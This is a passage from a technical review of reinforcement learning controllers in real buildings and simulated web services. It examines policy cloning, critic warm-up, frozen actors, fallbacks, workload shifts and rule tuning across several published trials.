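Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) later tested a modified version of Gnu-RL in an occupied house in Indiana, as described in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*. They had planned to use the original, but practical limitations made it unworkable. They trained the modified version to imitate historical data from the house, and it then controlled the heat pump for a month by adjusting the thermostat.

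The learner used 20.9 per cent less energy than a constant thermostat setting, after a correction for weather. A conventional predictive controller, which ran for another month, saved 18.1 per cent. The uncertainty ranges are wide (2.6 to 38.3 per cent for the learner and 4.4 to 30.9 per cent for the predictive controller), so the trial doesn't show that either was better. The learner also kept the house cooler, which may account for some of its saving.

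The occupants reported discomfort three times under the learner, once soon after it took over and twice midway through the month. Imitation had not entirely removed the initial drop, and Mulayim and colleagues list safe initialisation among the unsolved problems. The learner's advantage was in engineering time, which they estimate at about six days for another house, compared with nine for the predictive controller. They also found that all earlier published trials of reinforcement learning in homes together lasted only 43 days.

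In *Practical deployment of reinforcement learning for building controls*, Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2025) used an ordinary neural network and PPO in a real office in Switzerland. Every five minutes, the network set a valve that sends hot water through the ceiling. They describe their work as the first real-world use of imitation learning for building control, although Chen and colleagues used it in 2019.

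The default rule opened the valve fully when the room fell below 21°C and closed it above 23°C. At 22°C the valve could be in either position, depending on which limit the room had reached last. Silvestri and colleagues' network received the temperature and the heating power from 15 and 30 minutes earlier, which helps show the valve's recent position. After being trained to copy 15 days of the rule's decisions, the network accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation in held-out valve settings.

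PPO began with a cloned actor and a new critic in an occupied building. The paper describes no fallback and no stage in which the actor was frozen while the critic trained. Over the next two weeks, the room stayed within its temperature range except on three mornings, when someone had opened a door or window.

This is weaker evidence for the safety of an untrained critic than it appears, because the critic had little opportunity to damage the policy or improve it. PPO updated the actor after every 576 decisions, or two days, which allows about seven updates in the trial. Each update made two passes through nine small batches, so the actor took about 126 steps in total. With Adam and a learning rate of 0.00001, a typical weight could have moved by only about 0.001.

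That also makes the reported savings hard to explain. The learner used 41 per cent less energy than the rule and had 43 per cent less temperature violation. Silvestri and colleagues attribute these gains largely to online learning, but the copy may have behaved differently from the rule before online learning began. For example, it could hold the valve partly open, while the rule could only open or close it fully. Running the frozen copy in the same weather would have separated the two effects.

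The comparison with the rule also took place in a detailed simulation of the office, not in the real one. The simulation was accurate on heating for the learner's own actions, giving 37.4 kilowatt-hours when the measured figure was 37.9. It was less accurate on temperature, with a typical error of about half a degree.

### When the workload changes

Traffic on a web service can double in an hour, whereas the weather around a building changes slowly. When traffic doubles, a policy copied from the shortest-queue rule still matches the rule, provided that the log it was trained on included such traffic. An actor that has since adapted to the old traffic may now do worse than the rule. The critic's values also become outdated. Suppose it has learned values of −10 for quiet states and −1,000 for busy ones, and heavier traffic lowers the true value of busy states to −3,000. Every decision in a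 busy period now seems about 2,000 worse than expected, so the critic misleads the actor in much the same way as an untrained one.

Hamadanian and colleagues studied this problem in simulation, partly with recorded traffic from a large web company. If any queue grew past 50 requests, their system fell back to sending no duplicates until every queue was below 3. They did not clone a policy or freeze the actor.

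Training on current traffic avoided the mismatch that had hurt the offline policies, but it caused catastrophic forgetting. While the neural network adapted to a second workload, it lost what it had learned about the first and had to relearn it when that workload returned.

Their remedy was a separate policy for each workload. A classifier recognises the current workload from the arrival rate and size of requests, and the system uses and trains only the matching policy. When a new workload appears, the learner explores once and then stops. A classifier that was wrong 10 per cent of the time worked well enough.

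The benefit of using separate policies depended on how quickly the workloads alternated. When each workload lasted as long as a policy needs to converge, separate policies did much better than a single one, even if the single policy received the arrival rate and request sizes as inputs. When the workloads switched a thousand times faster, the single policy with these inputs did equally well, because its training data always contained a mixture of all the workloads.

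Slow changes also caused trouble for a single policy. On a recorded day in which traffic rose and fell smoothly, separate policies performed 22 per cent better on average. The single policy had stopped exploring by the time the traffic changed, so it could make only small adjustments. A general-purpose method for detecting changes did no better than the single policy, because it is designed for predictable systems with abrupt, lasting changes. Hamadanian and colleagues therefore recommend building the detector from an engineer's knowledge of the system.

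The second case was a simulated video service, in which the learner chose the picture quality for every few seconds of video. At first it made only the choices that were unlikely to interrupt playback, and an existing rule made the rest. The learner then gradually took over the riskier choices. It outperformed the rule when it used a separate policy for each type of audience, but not when it used a single policy.

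A single policy is sometimes enough when the workload changes. In simulation, Peng and colleagues added two new kinds of job after 1,000 updates and two more after 2,000. Their single network gradually caught up with one trained on all the kinds from the start. The old jobs continued alongside the new ones, which probably made forgetting less of a problem.

An operator could combine separate policies with the schedule by starting each new workload from the cloned policy and freezing that policy until a new critic is ready. This would limit the damage from an outdated critic, but the operator would have to wait for a new critic with every workload. If the traffic changed again before the critic was ready, the actor would have no time to improve.

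### What the trials reveal about the frozen actor

None of these trials isolates the effect of the frozen-actor stage. The table compares the parts that each design used, with "no" meaning that the paper describes no such part:

| Trial | Setting | Cloned the default policy | Trained a critic first | Froze the actor | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Real conference room | Yes | Suggested, using the old controller's log | No | No, but limits on airflow |
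| Silvestri and colleagues | Real office, with the rules simulated | Yes | No | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Testbed | Yes | Only a predictor of the rules' cost | No | Yes |
| Peng and colleagues | Testbed and simulation | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hamadanian and colleagues | Simulation | No | No | No | Yes |
| Mao and colleagues | Simulation | No | No | No | Yes |

The trial in the Indiana house compared complete controllers with each other and with a constant setting, so it can't isolate the stage either.

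A suitable experiment would start several learners from the same copy of the default policy, with the same fallback and learning rates, and freeze the actor for an initial period in only some of them. It would record the early drop in performance as well as the final result. OnSlicing's testbed could run this quickly because a simulated day takes about eight minutes, so a frozen period covering a full week of traffic would take less than an hour. In an occupied building the same period would take a week, and differences in weather could hide a small effect unless the researchers had many similar rooms.

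### Tuning the existing rules

Engineers can also keep the default policy and let the learner adjust only the policy's settings. In Hamadanian and colleagues' proxy, the shortest-queue rule still picks the server. The learner chooses how long the proxy waits before sending a duplicate request, from six timeouts between 3 and 300 milliseconds, or turns duplicates off.

*Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to heating, in simulation. Its actor changes the thermostat setting by a small amount at each step, within a fixed comfort range, and an ordinary control loop operates the heating. If the range is 20 to 23°C and the setting is 22.5°C, a request to raise it by 1 degree raises it only to 23°C. Occupants and engineers can see the actor's choice on the thermostat, which would be harder if a network controlled the equipment directly.

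The reward in this work measures improvement over a simple reference controller under the same simulated conditions. Baseline regret requires a similar comparison, which an operator of a live system can only estimate.

As in residual policy learning, the learner can start by making no changes, which avoids any cloning error. An untrained critic can still push the settings in the wrong direction, but only within the limits. A critic warm-up is therefore less urgent, though it could prevent a period of poor settings.

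Silvestri and colleagues noticed that their rule often overheated the office because the ceiling stayed warm after the valve closed. In the simulated office, they lowered the rule's upper limit by hand from 23 to 22°C. Going by their percentages, this reduced temperature violations by about a third and energy use by about 5 per cent. The learner still used 38 per cent less energy than the improved rule, but its violations were only 13 per cent lower.

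The structure of the rules limits how much tuning can improve them. OnSlicing's rules came from a search, yet they used 2.6 times as many resources as the trained learner. For each slice, the search had covered only two or three of the ten quantities that the learner could change.

A setting can also be unsafe even when it is within its allowed limits. A 3-millisecond timeout is within the proxy's range but is risky in heavy traffic, and the occupants of the Indiana house were uncomfortable even though the learner only adjusted their thermostat. A learner that tunes rules still needs a fallback, which can be as simple as restoring the original settings.
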